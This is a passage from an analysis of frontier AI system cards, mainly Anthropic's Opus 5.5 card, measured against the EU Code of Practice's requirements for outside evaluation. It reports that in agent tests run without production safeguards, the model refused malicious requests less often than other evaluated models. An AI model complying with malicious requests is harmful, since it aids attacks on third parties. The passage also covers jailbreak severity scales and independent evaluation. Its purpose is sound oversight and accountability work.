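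On alignment, the card refers readers to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) for the argument that catastrophic harm is unlikely. Much of the report concerns Mythos 5 and an unnamed "Model 2", with about a page on other models, so readers have to work out which part applies to Opus 5.5. The report also contains a review by Claude, which doesn't count as an independent external evaluation.

Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak. "Critical" is the top level of the company's draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, so this does not rule out less serious ones. The weight of the finding also depends on how long and how hard people looked. Anthropic reports that it temporarily widened its safety margin against jailbreaks because of the model's capabilities, the sort of adjustment the Code expects when safeguards are uncertain.

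When tested as a software agent, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated. Anthropic ran these tests without the additional safeguards it applies in production. The result is useful evidence about the model's own training, but it would be wrong to quote it as the refusal rate of the product customers use.

The card also gives some clues about whether Anthropic could have skipped outside evaluation for a particular risk, though only the AI Office would see the company's full argument for an exemption. On biological and chemical risks, Opus 5.5 "differed only modestly" from Mythos 5.1, so Anthropic might be able to argue that Opus 5.5 was similarly safe. On hacking, Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 in every evaluation in the card, so the exemption would depend on whether the gains were negligible, or too small to raise the risk materially.

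### Ratings of companies

A rating can help a reader decide how closely to examine a company's claims. OpenAI's 90% for elicitation in the December 2025 study by Stelling and colleagues reflects how well the company justified its methods in writing. A company with a high score may still have run out of time when testing a particular model.

The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index gives more detail about outside testing, but it records only the longest access that any evaluator received. An answer of "over 5 weeks" could mean that one biology team had that long while the hacking team had four days.

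Neither exercise can replace the checklist, since a company's rating is at best indirect evidence about a single evaluation. The ratings are more useful for suggesting what to check. For example, if a company promises in its framework to make repeated attempts with strong tools, a reader can look for the number of attempts and the list of tools in the next system card.

### Official guidance and companies' own claims

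A provider's statement that it followed its own framework doesn't show that it met the Code. OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 under its Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic assessed Opus 5.5 under its Responsible Scaling Policy and its Frontier Compliance Framework. The companies set the thresholds in these documents themselves, so a company could meet all of them and still give its testers less time than Appendix 3.4 requires.

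In a July 2025 statement that the Future of Life Institute republished, the Code's drafting chairs asked the AI Office to keep giving guidance on how to comply as the technology changes. They also wanted the Code reviewed regularly, for example every two years, and updated urgently in exceptional cases. The European Commission has issued guidelines on key concepts for general-purpose models. The Office's information requests in August 2026 covered outside evaluations, so it has begun asking companies about some of the items on the checklist.

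Companies could answer many of the remaining questions without running new tests. Each signatory could publish its Model Report's description of evaluators' access and resources alongside the system card, with genuine trade secrets removed. Stating that an evaluator had the final checkpoint for 12 business days, with a cap of 50 parallel runs, would reveal very little to a competitor.
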